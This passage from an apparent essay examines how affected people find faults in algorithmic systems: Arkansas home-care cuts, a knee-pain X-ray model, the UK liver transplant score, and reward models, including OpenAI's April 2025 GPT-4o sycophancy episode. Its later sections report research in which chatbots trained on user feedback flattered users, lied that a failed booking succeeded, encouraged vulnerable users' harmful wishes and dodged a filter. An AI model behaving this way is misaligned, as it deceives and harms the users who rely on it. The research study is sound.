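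Both errors were faults of implementation, since the software departed from the method its designers intended. In effect, each error left a diagnosis out of the calculation. Correcting the code would fix these errors but not a flaw in the design. Suppose two people fall into a group that gets 30 hours a week, and one lives with a husband who cooks while the other lives alone. If the assessment doesn't take this into account, even software without errors will give them the same hours, and once nurses lose their discretion, nobody can adjust them. Inconsistent assessments are a separate fault, because two nurses could give different answers about the same person even if the code and the design were sound.

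An investigator could tell these causes apart by first running the corrected software on the original answers. If that restores the lost hours, the implementation was at fault. If it doesn't, a second nurse could repeat the assessment without seeing the first nurse's answers. If the hours stay low after both checks, the cause is probably the design or a deliberate decision to spend less.

Seven recipients sued in state court in January 2017, and in November the Arkansas Supreme Court unanimously upheld a temporary order protecting their hours. In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the state from using the algorithm because it had skipped the public notice that the law requires before adopting a rule. The next week he held the department in contempt for violating his order, as Davis reported in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*. Public notice is meant to let people object before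 a rule takes effect, so the state had skipped the step at which someone with cerebral palsy might have asked how the formula would treat her.

The ban came about 28 months after the algorithm was introduced, and it did not end the cuts. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, the advocates' own account, describes the replacement as technically simpler but says it classified 30% of the people on the programme as ineligible for any care. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette covered a later lawsuit by Jacquelyn Dearmore, aged 71, whose weekly care hours fell from 33 to 24 after the new type of assessment. According to the suit, she had to skip about one meal a day.

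### Pain that the X-ray grade didn't explain

Patients can also help expose a fault without complaining, if researchers treat what patients report as data. Radiologists usually grade knee osteoarthritis on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which dates from 1957. Black patients in the US report more pain than other patients with the same grade. People sometimes presume that such differences come from causes outside the body, such as stress or economic hardship (Tradeoffs, 2021). Emma Pierson and co-authors, some of whom had worked on the cost study, tested whether part of the difference came from the knee itself.

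Researchers trained a neural network to predict patients' reported pain from their X-rays. Radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain (95% confidence interval, 3% to 16%), while the network's predictions accounted for 43%. If Black patients reported 10 points more pain on average, the gap would shrink to 9.1 points among patients with the same grade and to 5.7 points among patients with the same prediction.

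The network used only information that radiologists could also see, but it learned to predict patients' reported pain instead of the standard grade. A simple example shows why this matters. Suppose that an X-ray shows two kinds of damage, $a$ and $b$, that pain equals $a + b$, and that the standard grade counts only $a$. Suppose also that $a$ averages 10 in both Black patients and other patients, while $b$ averages 4 in Black patients and 1 in the others. A network trained to reproduce the grades will learn to ignore $b$, because $b$ doesn't help predict them. It will rate both groups at 10, and more training data won't correct this. A network trained on reported pain will learn to count $b$ as well, and will rate the groups at 14 and 11. Both networks receive $b$ in their inputs, so replacing radiologists' grades with patients' reports as the label is enough to recover it.

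This works only for causes of pain that are visible in the input. Stress presumably leaves no mark on an X-ray, so it could explain some of the remaining 57% of the gap, as could damage that X-rays don't show. The training data also have to include enough patients with $b$ for the network to learn about it, and Pierson and co-authors found that their result depended on a racially and economically diverse training set. In any design like this, a network might also detect a patient's race from the image and predict more pain for Black patients, which would narrow the gap without finding any damage. Better predictions among patients of the same race would be evidence against that.

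Patients had been reporting this pain for years, so in one sense they found the fault. But each knew only that her knee hurt more than her doctor expected. Finding the pattern took thousands of reports and researchers willing to treat them as evidence about knees. The usual presumption that stress explains the pain resembles what Fricker calls testimonial injustice, because it accepts that the patient is in pain but discounts what she says about its cause. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, notes that reliance on the standard grades affects how doctors treat minority and low-income patients. But the research used existing X-rays and did not itself change anyone's treatment.

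### The UK's liver score

The best example of a warning that came in time is from the UK, where the warning had no effect. In March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that allocates donated organs, began offering livers from donors who had died of brain injury to named patients across the country. Most adults on the waiting list compete on a Transplant Benefit Score. NHS Blood and Transplant defines it as

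$$\text{TBS} = M_2 - M_1$$

where $M_2$ is the patient's estimated survival over five years with this particular liver and $M_1$ is their estimated survival over five years on the waiting list. According to Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, livers previously went to hospitals by region, and each hospital chose among its own patients by need.

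The five-year limit does most of the damage to younger patients. Here are two hypothetical patients whose futures are known exactly:

| Patient | Years of life without a transplant | Years with one | Lifetime gain | Gain within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 4 | 35 | 31 | 1 |
| Aged 60 | 2 | 15 | 13 | 3 |

The older patient gets the liver, although the younger one would gain more than twice as many years. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the five-year limit also undermines the score's purpose. About 85% of patients survive for five years after a transplant, so $M_2$ is about 4.5 years for most groups and hardly affects the ranking. The score therefore mostly measures how soon patients will die without a transplant. The developers chose five years because longer follow-up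 data weren't readily available.

In 2015, almost three years before the scheme began, a patient group pointed out through official channels that a five-year limit would understate the benefit to younger patients. It added that a long wait deprives them of careers and families. "Younger patients have not yet had the chance to live their lives," it wrote. Narayanan and colleagues could not establish why the limit remained at the launch and after a revision in 2022. They suggest that the developers may not have realized how severe the effect would be.

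The next patient to find the problem was Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, who learned by accident that the score existed. When she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand. She eventually found an online calculator built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team, which showed her how strongly the score favored older patients. The Financial Times published her story in November 2023, along with a statement by the liver specialist Palak Trivedi that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were.

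Clinicians supplied the systematic evidence. A 2024 modelling study, quoted in the joint patient response *NLOS Review* (PSC Support, 2025), found that some older patients who weren't ill enough to join the waiting list had a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with severe disease. According to NHS figures that TechInformed took from a BBC report, younger people waited 156 days longer on average than patients over 60.

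In the scheme's favour, deaths in the early months on the waiting list fell after it began, and death rates evened out across age groups. The longer-term figures are less clear. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list before the scheme, compared with between 6% and 12% in the periods since. Judged by its stated aim of benefit, the scheme wrongly leaves out the years after the fifth, but someone who thinks that livers should go to whoever will die soonest might not consider its treatment of younger patients a fault.

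### Cancer and quality of life in the same score

The score's second fault concerned patients with liver cancer, and this time professionals noticed first. Other things being equal, the waiting-list model had predicted that a patient with cancer would live longer than one without it. For about the first three years, patients with liver cancer rarely got livers through the score. NHS Blood and Transplant updated its estimates in October 2022, and *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) criticised the score's outputs the following March.

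The developers had fitted separate models for patients with and without cancer, on different data sources, so no single coefficient looked wrong. The error became visible only when someone added cancer to a simulated patient and the predicted survival rose. Meredith could run a similar test for age with the calculator. A reader of the essay by Narayanan and colleagues pointed to a published reply defending the score on the grounds that young patients with cancer tend to have more stable livers and can do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That may justify giving some of them lower priority, but it doesn't make it plausible that cancer improves survival.

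Patients' most distinctive addition has been quality of life on the waiting list, a term that neither the developers' models nor the critics' simulations contained. In April 2025 seven patient organizations asked for the scheme to count it. One person described waiting more than three years, unable to work or do anything except nap on the sofa. Another had an itch so severe that she could hardly sleep and feared she would be sectioned (detained in a psychiatric hospital). These harms would remain even if the score predicted lifetime survival perfectly, so quality of life is a missing term, whereas the five-year limit is closer to a bad proxy.

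The organizations wrote in response to a formal review. British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) also invited patients and families to complete a survey for it. By September 2025 the review had a draft report. PSC Support, a charity for people with a bile duct disease that often strikes in early adulthood, responded and cited the draft's recommendations, which include a need-based score that takes in quality of life, no unadjusted use of age, a score calculator and an appeals process. According to the draft, no validated tool yet exists for measuring quality of life in this setting. PSC Support was troubled to read that the health service had left some previously agreed changes unimplemented for more than five years.

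The existing scheme was still running that October. In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation, but gave no start date. Rowe co-wrote the 2023 critique.

The same body has just changed a simpler rule, which put children in the UK behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or over. *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (The News International, 2026) reports that children waited five times as long as adults, and that after pressure from doctors and families they will get much higher priority from the second week of December 2026. Unlike the other cases, this was a written rule and not a learned objective. It is a useful contrast with the liver score because people could see which patients the rule put last without using a calculator.

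### Who found each fault

| Case | What the system predicted or scored | Fault | Who found it, and how | Time taken | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care management | Next year's medical cost | Cost understated Black patients' illness | Researchers, from a hospital's internal data | About six years from the earliest scores studied to publication | The maker tested a new label |
| Arkansas home care | A care group that fixed weekly hours | Software mishandled diabetes and cerebral palsy | Patients noticed cuts, and errors emerged in litigation | About 28 months from launch to ban | A new system, with new cuts |
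| Knee pain | Radiologists' grade | The grade missed painful damage | Researchers, from patients' pain reports | Decades | A research model |
| Liver score, age | Survival gain within five years | Later years didn't count | A patient group foresaw it, then a patient and clinicians demonstrated it | Ten years from warning to recommended change | A redesign is under way |
| Liver score, cancer | Survival gain within five years | Cancer raised predicted survival | Clinicians and official monitoring | About four and a half years from launch to revision | New estimates in 2022 |

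Affected people noticed a fault when they had something to compare. People in Arkansas could compare their hours with the previous year's, and Meredith could change a patient's age in a calculator and compare the results. The patients whom the cost algorithm passed over had no such comparison, so greater determination would not have helped them. The patient group that gave the 2015 warning didn't need one, because it knew what the score would predict and could work out the consequence. This suggests that publishing the target in plain words before launch is an easy way to help people find faults. It would have helped in the cost case too, though the liver case shows that a correct objection to a published target may still change nothing for a decade.

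Nobody can calculate a detection rate from these cases, because they include only faults that somebody found. Suppose 100 health algorithms wrongly cut a service people already have, and 1,000 wrongly fail to offer people a service they have never had. If patients expose half of the first kind and 1% of the second, the known cases will be 50 wrongful cuts and 10 failures to offer. Anyone reading about those 60 cases would conclude that wrongful cuts are the main problem and that patients are good at catching them, even though 990 failures to offer remained undetected.

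The 2015 warning has a similar weakness as evidence. People quote it because it turned out to be right, but the case doesn't show how many of the consultation's other objections were false alarms. The cases do refute two sweeping claims, that patients can't understand a complex score well enough to criticize it and that a fault gets repaired once someone has explained it. The staff who told Meredith she wouldn't understand were wrong, and a patient group had understood the problem before the score was in use.

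## What preference data leave out of reward models

Unlike the patients whom the cost algorithm passed over, people who use a chatbot often get to judge its answers, and companies turn those judgments into an objective for further training. Nobody has to write down what makes an answer good. Considerations that no designer thought of could still affect the judgments, because someone comparing two answers can weigh accuracy, tone, length or anything else she cares about. But the data record only her choice, and people sometimes choose answers that harm them.

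### How choices become scores

To build a reward model, developers show people a prompt with two answers, $a$ and $b$, and record which answer each person prefers. They then look for the scores $u$ that best explain all the choices, usually under the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the model predicts that people will split evenly between them. If one answer scores 1 point higher, the model predicts that 73% will prefer it, and a difference of 2 points raises that to 88%. Fitting adjusts the scores to match people's choices, so if 73% chose $a$, its score ends up 1 point higher than the other answer's. Only the difference matters, because adding the same amount to both scores changes no prediction.

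Each record typically contains a prompt, two answers and a choice. It leaves out who made the choice, why, how much the difference mattered to them, and what happened after they took the advice. The formula estimates the strength of the preference by assuming that all the choices come from one person whose judgment varies slightly, so a narrow majority counts as a sign that the two answers are about equally good.

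Suppose a chatbot can respond to people's business plans with flattery or with candor. Flattery leaves 60% of raters better off by 1 than candor does, because they enjoy it and do nothing rash. It leaves the other 40% worse off by 10, because they invest their savings. The average effect of flattery is therefore $0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 10 = -3.4$. But if each rater picks the answer that is better for her, a reward model fitted to these choices will score flattery higher than candor by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Training on those scores will push the chatbot towards flattery.

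The gap would still be 0.41 if the minority lost 1,000 each or only 0.5 each. In the second case, flattery would raise average utility by 0.4 and should get the higher reward. Collecting more comparisons can't distinguish these cases, because the raters make the same choices in all of them.

The example also assumes that people know how an answer will affect them. If half of those who will lose money don't foresee the loss and also choose flattery, the share choosing flattery rises to 80% and the gap to 1.39.

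### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' judgments but the reward model doesn't receive. Hidden context includes the missing context behind the clinic nurses' judgments, raters' identities, the instructions they followed, and their lapses of judgment.

One example is an imaginary assistant for students applying to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. After the company trains the assistant on customer feedback, it mentions the grant less often. This is slightly more convenient for most users but very costly for the students who needed the money.

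With only two answers, the majority's choice gets the higher score. With more than two, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda count, which is the average share of raters who prefer an answer to each of the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs. The Borda count is an old voting rule, and it can give surprising results. Suppose raters rank three answers to the business plan as follows:

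| Share of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Flattering | Balanced | Blunt |
| 40% | Balanced | Blunt | Flattering |

The flattering answer wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. The balanced answer wins 40% against the flattering one and 100% against the blunt one. Its average of 70% gives it the highest score, even though most raters prefer the flattering answer to it. If the developers hadn't included a blunt answer, the flattering one would have won. So what the chatbot learns depends partly on which alternatives the developers tested.

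Raters can also exploit the rule. If the 60% pretended to prefer the blunt answer to the balanced one, the balanced answer's average would fall to 40% and the flattering answer would rank first.

Scores fitted to pooled judgments still rank answers correctly by average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. The ranking can go wrong when an answer affects some people very differently from others, as in the flattery and Pell Grant examples. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, however many it has, because losses as different as 10 and 0.5 can produce the same comparisons.

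Asking people how strongly they feel would supply some of the missing information. If the raters of the business plan reported gains of 1 and losses of 10, an ordinary regression on those numbers would recover the average of $-3.4$. But this requires people to use the scale in the same way, and it rewards anyone who exaggerates. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

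One proposed way to detect hidden context is to have the reward model estimate a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that something unrecorded is affecting people's judgments of that answer. Across all answers, $r^2$ is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers themselves, and the rest comes from hidden context.

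They tested this on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. In half of the comparisons, raters had picked the more helpful answer, and in the other half the less harmful one. One version of the method gave an $r^2$ of 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. A second version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the mixture without any information about which instructions the raters had followed. However, 0.53 was the result for the combined data in one version and for the harmlessness data alone in the other. An $r^2$ is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison, which a company with one pooled dataset may not have.

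The ranges also helped with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of them. That figure fell to 13.4% when the second version scored each answer near the bottom of its range, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

The method depends on people disagreeing. If nearly everyone likes flattery when they read it, scores for flattering answers will fall in a narrow range and the method won't detect a problem. Where people do disagree, the method shows which answers divide them but not why. It could flag the flattering reply to the business plan, but it couldn't show that the minority stood to lose their savings.

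### When users write their own prompts

Companies often collect preferences from people who are asking their own questions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that this creates confounding, where an unrecorded fact about someone influences both what she asks and which answer she prefers. For example, medical experts ask more specialized questions and also prefer more technical answers. A reward model could learn from their preferences that specialized questions call for technical answers, and a chatbot trained with that model would then give a technical answer to a frightened patient who asked about a rare disease.

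To measure the effect, they used an extended version of the Anthropic data, with synthetic labels showing which answer would win under each aim, helpfulness or harmlessness. They then varied how often a user's aim matched the type of prompt. At 50%, users' aims were unrelated to the type of prompt they wrote. At 100%, users who cared about helpfulness wrote all the prompts from the helpfulness data, and users who cared about harmlessness wrote the rest. Each training set had 30,000 comparisons. The table shows how often two of their reward models picked the right answer on new examples, where guessing would score 50%. Training discourages the adversarial model from storing information about the user's aim in its representation of the text.

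| Training examples where aim and prompt match | Basic model, matched tests | Basic model, mismatched tests | Adversarial model, matched tests | Adversarial model, mismatched tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% | 60.0% | 66.3% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 62.5% | 58.4% | 67.6% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 64.1% | 54.9% | 68.4% | 53.5% |

As the link got stronger, both models generally improved on matched examples and got worse on mismatched ones. A company that tested its reward model on data collected in the usual way would see only the improvement. The adversarial design helped at every link strength except 100%, where the training data contained no mismatched examples.

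A second experiment had a similar result for two qualities of an answer, truthfulness and following instructions. When the two had a correlation of 0.6 in the training data, a reward model was right 67.8% of the time on similar data, but only 59.7% of the time when one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. The correlation is 0.63 in the full dataset that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar drew on.

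In the first experiment, the researchers gave the reward models each user's aim. Companies rarely know users' aims, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar leave that harder case unsolved. They recommend asking people why they made their choices and assigning them prompts at random. Random assignment would break the link between aims and prompts, but people would then be judging answers to questions they didn't ask. Someone judging a stranger's question about a divorce knows less about the marriage than the person who asked, and won't be affected by the answer.

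### What causal reward models can repair

Reward models also pick up features, such as length, that accompany good answers but aren't the reason people prefer them. Many earlier remedies work only if developers name the feature in advance. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, a method meant to remove this requirement. CausalRM splits the reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts and calculates the score from the first part alone. A second network learns to predict people's preferences from the other part, and training removes from that part whatever improves the predictions. Useful information should therefore end up in the first part and irrelevant features in the second.

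To test CausalRM, researchers inserted the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. They then added it to test answers regardless of which ones people preferred. Training on the altered data instead of the original lowered an ordinary reward model's accuracy on the main test sets by 11.4 percentage points, and CausalRM's by 1.7. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) similarly aims to make scores rely less on length, style and noisy judgments. Its method builds each score from a small number of factors that can't be negative, and models uncertainty about those factors.

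Yang and colleagues describe their inserted phrase as a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, but the phrase doesn't flatter anyone. They added it after people had chosen, so it can't have caused any of the choices. Real flattery is a harder problem because it often does cause people's choices, so a method that keeps the causes of those choices will keep flattery too.

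These methods can stop a reward model from relying on irrelevant features, but they can't add information missing from the choices, such as how strongly people felt, what happened to them later, or what anyone other than the raters would have wanted. Even a perfect causal reward model would score the flattering reply to the business plan 0.41 higher.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The chatbot flattered people, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment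 was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in weights can make training reward flattery. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a candid one, and the thumbs signal scores it 3 points above. Raising the thumbs signal's share of the weight from 20% to 30% moves the flattering answer from 0.2 points behind to 0.2 points ahead, so training encourages flattery instead of discouraging it.

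Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran the model on its standard test sets, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The users who got the new version liked it. They were also more likely to come back daily, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

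OpenAI says that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told The New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal review.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25, and users began complaining immediately. On Sunday night the company changed the chatbot's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

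The testers were the only people to raise the problem before the release. But the numbers were favorable, and the testers had only an impression, with no measure of how often the fault occurred or how much harm it did. The ratings accurately showed that people enjoyed the new version, but OpenAI mistakenly treated this as evidence that it was good for them. Public complaints revealed the fault within two days. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists users' reports that ChatGPT had supported someone's decision to stop taking medication and told another person that he was a messenger from God. Some users were testing it on purpose, including one who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe," which ChatGPT said had potential.

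Complaints worked less well against flattery that was already there. OpenAI restored a version from late March, though Sam Altman, its chief executive, acknowledged that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. The March version had been in use for about a month without a rollback. Like the people in Arkansas whose care hours fell, ChatGPT's users seem to have been better at noticing a sudden change than at judging the level they were used to.

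People who believe flattery also have little reason to complain about it, and one of the first warnings about ChatGPT's new behavior came as praise. In March, Altman and other executives received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The company's strategy chief said these emails alerted them to the new behavior. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases can't show how often such crises happen, or how many would have happened without the chatbot.

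The episode involved more than one kind of fault. OpenAI had already written in its Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave, that they should not be sycophantic, so it hadn't overlooked the issue. The new signal was a bad proxy for benefit to the user, and adding it reduced the weight on the signal that opposed flattery. The omission was in the release tests, which didn't measure sycophancy.

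### Why people approve of answers that harm them

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental evidence that enthusiastic ratings for a harmful chatbot were not peculiar to one update. The researchers first gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's users had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every one of these posts, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

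They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, participants imagined being one of these writers and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-round chat with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Afterward, people in the sycophantic group rated themselves 25% more "in the right" than people in the other group did, and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined cases. Across the three experiments, people still rated the sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted their source more, and were about 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

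These experiments measured what people intended to do after a single exchange, not whether they later apologized. They compared approval with disapproval, so a neutral answer might have had a different effect. The live chats had no crowd verdict on who was at fault, and some participants may have been right not to apologize. But the Reddit cases did have such a verdict, and the results there were in the same direction.

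Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that the flattery changed the judgment people used to rate it. Someone who becomes more certain she was right after a chatbot agrees with her has good reason, from her point of view, to rate it highly. Participants often described the sycophantic models as objective or fair. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but didn't reduce its effect on their views. The other person in the quarrel may miss out on an apology and has no way to rate the reply.

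Ratings can also miss harm because people can't see what a chatbot has done. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small open models on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when told about the error, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. A real customer would discover the lie at the airport, long after giving the chatbot a positive rating.

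In another setting, users talked to the chatbot as they might to a therapist. The researchers made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning that these users rewarded the chatbot for supporting harmful wishes, such as a return to drugs. The model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Someone who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a gameable user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

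This targeting requires information about the person giving the feedback. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has none about a paid rater, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters have in common. When the feedback comes from users, memory features and personal profiles give the model much more information about each person.

The experiments involved no real people, and the researchers chose what the simulated users would reward. They concede that one of their four settings, in which users have a good experience after following harmful advice, is unrealistic. The experiments show that training can produce targeted harm if a small share of users give the kind of feedback simulated here, but they don't show how large that share is among real users.

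### Whether later models and written rules close the gaps

After rolling back the April version, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It also mentioned exploring broader public input into ChatGPT's default behavior. If OpenAI measures long-term satisfaction by how often people return, it could repeat the mistake, since users came back more often to the April version and Cheng's participants were keener to return to the sycophantic models. Asking people a month later how the advice had turned out would come closer to supplying the missing information.

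OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behavior block its release, even when its metrics are good. Georgetown Law observed in July 2025 that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and hadn't arranged for outsiders to verify them.

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default that August, was less validating and pushed back against delusions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the organization Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI said it had improved its safeguards in long conversations. These tests date from 2025 and don't show how today's models behave.

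After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people, but an A/B test with 10,000 participants would include only about seven such users. Those seven could have terrible experiences without noticeably changing the average rating.

A different complaint about GPT-5 was much more common, or at least louder. Users found it cold and said they felt as if they had lost a friend. OpenAI responded by letting customers choose a friendlier personality. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. By then, complaints like those that had helped to remove flattery in April were helping to bring some of it back.

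A written rule can resist this kind of pressure, because it can count against an answer that users like. But a rule only helps if it affects training or blocks a release, and in April 2025 the Model Spec's rule against sycophancy did neither well enough. The rule's wording also matters. Part of it says the assistant shouldn't change its position just to agree with the user. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the reply "You did what's right for you". The reply is plainly flattery, but a test that checked only for agreement would pass it because it disagrees with the user.

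Williams and colleagues had a second AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data, in one version by following a list of principles like those in a constitution. This often reduced the harm, but no version worked reliably. In the booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about the ticket, but the chatbot instead learned to talk people out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder to recognize as misconduct than lying. Adding conventional safety data to the training had a worse side effect in the therapy setting, where it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but barely reduced the harmful behavior, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data.

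Rubrics give the reward more detail than a thumbs-up, but they also leave things out, as the padded answers in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment showed. Written rules and rubrics close the gaps their writers think of, provided somebody enforces them, but optimization tends to exploit the gaps that remain. The people who notice may again be users comparing the new version with the old one. A rule against flattering the user may also help her more than it helps the person she quarreled with, whose side of the story never reaches the chatbot.

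## Asking affected people what matters before a system is built

ChatGPT's users could complain about its flattery because they had its answers in front of them. Participatory elicitation happens before there is anything to react to. People have to recall or imagine what the system should take into account, and they leave out a lot even when the decision is their own.

### How much people leave out

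In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) report three experiments with business students. Each student wrote down every objective that mattered to them in a decision they knew well, then ticked the relevant items on a master list of about 30. Finally, they marked which ticked items matched something they had already written. The table gives averages per student.

| Decision | Students | Ticked as relevant | Already named | Recognized only on the list |
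|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a full-time MBA | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Choosing an executive MBA | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Choosing a summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The students had missed slightly more than half of the objectives they went on to tick, and the missed ones mattered to them. The executive students ranked their ten most important objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves, and 35% gave the top rank to an objective they had failed to name. The internship students were making the decision at the time and had a week to think about it, with a reminder halfway through. They rated the objectives they had missed an average of 6.8 on a nine-point scale of importance, compared with 7.4 for the ones they had named.

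A long list might lead people to tick objectives that don't matter to them, since ticking another box takes almost no effort. To check how carefully the internship students answered, the researchers had them rate an objective that nobody had mentioned, mentoring other employees. Its average rating was only 2.9, so the students weren't rating everything highly, though they might still have overrated items they remembered ticking. They were also generous in matching their own objectives to those on the long list. One decided that "provides an enjoyable environment" covered making good networking contacts, which made that student's own list look more complete than it was. The experiments don't show whether students who forgot objectives made worse choices.

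People leave out objectives even when they have skilled help. In the 1990s Keeney interviewed 12 executives to work out the objectives of Seagate Software, a new company formed from about a dozen acquisitions. In each interview, which lasted about an hour, he asked about customers, employees, shareholders and society, and the executives could correct their lists afterwards. The group eventually accepted 39 objectives, but the average executive had named only 14 of them.

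If patients are no better than the students at naming what matters to them, a patient who gets one question from the clinic will probably name about half of it. She may do worse, because the students had already made their decision or were making it, while she has to imagine a programme that doesn't exist yet.

### An incomplete list looks complete

The clinic could instead show patients the factors in its model and ask what is missing. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe their 1978 experiments, which suggest why this might not work. Students saw a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. It had six main branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. The students estimated what percentage of failures belonged to each branch.

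Other students saw a diagram with three of the six branches removed. Their estimate for "all other problems" should have risen by whatever the missing branches would have received. It rose much too little, and so did the estimate from professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience.

| Group | "Other" with the full diagram | "Other" needed after the cut | "Other" actually given |
|---|---|---|---|
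| Students, no starting, ignition or mischief branch | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students, no battery, fuel or engine branch | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics, no starting, ignition or mischief branch | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, which seems a little harsh. The mechanics made about 41% of the necessary adjustment, against 16% for students who saw the same cut diagram. The study included only 29 mechanics in total, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still adjusted too little.

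In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three possible reasons for the effect: availability, ambiguity and credibility. Availability means that people don't think of causes that aren't on the page. Credibility is a more reasonable mistake, in which people trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important. Patients might well trust a hospital in the same way. If they see a neat chart of illness, age and past treatment, they could conclude that somebody has already considered the bus and rejected it.

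### Prompts that draw out more

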